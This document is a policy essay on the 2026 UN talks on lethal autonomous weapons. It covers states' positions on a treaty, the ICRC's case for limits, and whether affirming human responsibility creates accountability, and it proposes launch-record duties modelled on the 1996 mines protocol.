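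On the last evening the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice for extending a deadline. The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September but dated it 4 September. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

The report contains a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which the group had been unable to produce for years. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. A weapon meets the description if people give it a category of target and it selects which objects to attack. The description treats targets differently if officers have themselves picked out a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation. The captain's drone is covered because she tells it to look for launchers and it finds them.

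The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records how delegations assessed the result a week later, at a meeting to prepare the convention's five-yearly Review Conference. Austria complained that the text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice. France was happier with the text but listed subjects that still needed work, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission and how to implement accountability in practice.

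The cuts removed the references to design, manufacture and transfer, so the report deals mostly with the people who use a weapon and much less with those who chose its training data or sold it to another army. Legal reviews of new weapons remain. Brazil had argued that design is the most critical phase, because decisions made then determine whether anyone can comply later. In 1947, Wiener thought that the people who develop and supply weapons bore the most responsibility.

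### Two more years

Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states called for negotiations. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states in favour, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 after the September session. Of those 76, 70 were parties to the convention, making up 55 per cent of its members. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, had urged the group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations. Decisions required consensus, however, so none of these majorities could settle the matter.

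The Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* names seven states that had proposed starting negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The group may recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

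In September, Russia had said that existing law, including international humanitarian law, already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it had heard no convincing argument for new restrictions. It expects such weapons to reduce the harm that wars do. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Most governments agree that existing law applies fully to these weapons. Russia's case for letting each state decide on the form of control is much weaker, because a state that chooses its own definition can easily meet it.

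The United States also opposes a binding treaty, according to a Swiss broadcaster that Yeni Şafak cites. In its published reasons, the US delegation wanted more time to establish how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new review. It proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The question about modifications matters because if a software update changes how a drone recognises launchers, the old test results may no longer apply. But experts could study this during treaty negotiations as easily as before them.

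Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle the questions the last one had left open, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law for itself. Panama doubted that a group which repeated ten years of debate was worth its cost, and suggested that it meet for no more than five days if it had no mandate to negotiate. At the close of the conference, Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. That is a good reason to move quickly, but a mandate to negotiate would not have removed the veto, so Russia could have joined negotiations in November and blocked the resulting treaty two years later.

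The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its case on unpredictability. A soldier who fires a rifle knows roughly where the bullet will go, while someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when. ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can predict, and allowing others to attack only objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but a lorry carrying ammunition is a target only because of how it is being used, and a drone is more likely to misidentify that use. After the conference, the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that a month earlier, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states had voted to call for negotiations.

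Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them because separate forums might deepen the divisions. A treaty among willing states would give their officers clear duties, but it would not bind some of the armies most likely to use these weapons.

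### Whether affirming responsibility creates any

The responsibility clause does make it harder for a government that accepts it to blame a machine for a massacre. This has some value, since people in experiments were quite willing to blame machines.

But even if nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, it may be that no person is responsible either. Sparrow also thought that machines cannot be responsible, and he used this as a premise to argue that nobody is. The draft keeps people responsible "for their decisions", but when a drone attacks a lorry in its nineteenth minute, the captain can reply that she decided to launch the drone and never decided to attack the lorry. The clause also makes people responsible "in accordance with applicable international law", so it does not make her liable unless that law already does.

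Before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Other governments may disagree, and lawyers may one day cite the report as evidence of how states understood the law in 2026, but statements like Türkiye's will make that harder.

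Stop Killer Robots told the group in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. That goes too far, because a captain who launches a drone she knows she cannot control is responsible for launching it, just as the driver with epilepsy was responsible for getting into the car. But the coalition is right that a declaration of responsibility cannot make up for missing control. If the captain had no test results and no way to call the drone back, repeating that she remains responsible only makes her a more convenient person to blame.

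The practical duties in the draft could create new responsibility, because they would give particular people jobs to do. If a state must provide training that covers the drone's limitations, somebody has to write the course, and that person is at fault if it omits the lorries. If a state must investigate incidents, an officer who deletes the recordings has broken a rule. Russia wanted the draft only to encourage these measures, and the United States did not recognise the duty to investigate as existing law.

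The 1996 protocol on mines offers a stronger model. It makes each party responsible for all the mines it has laid and requires it to record where they are and clear them after the fighting, whether or not anyone was careless. It also requires states to punish people who wilfully kill civilians in breach of its rules. A similar clause for autonomous weapons could require an army to record, for every launch, who ordered it, the area and time allowed, the permitted targets and the error rate the officer had seen. The state would have to disclose the record after a wrongful attack and compensate the victims. The lorry driver's family would then have a claim, and investigators would know whom to question first.
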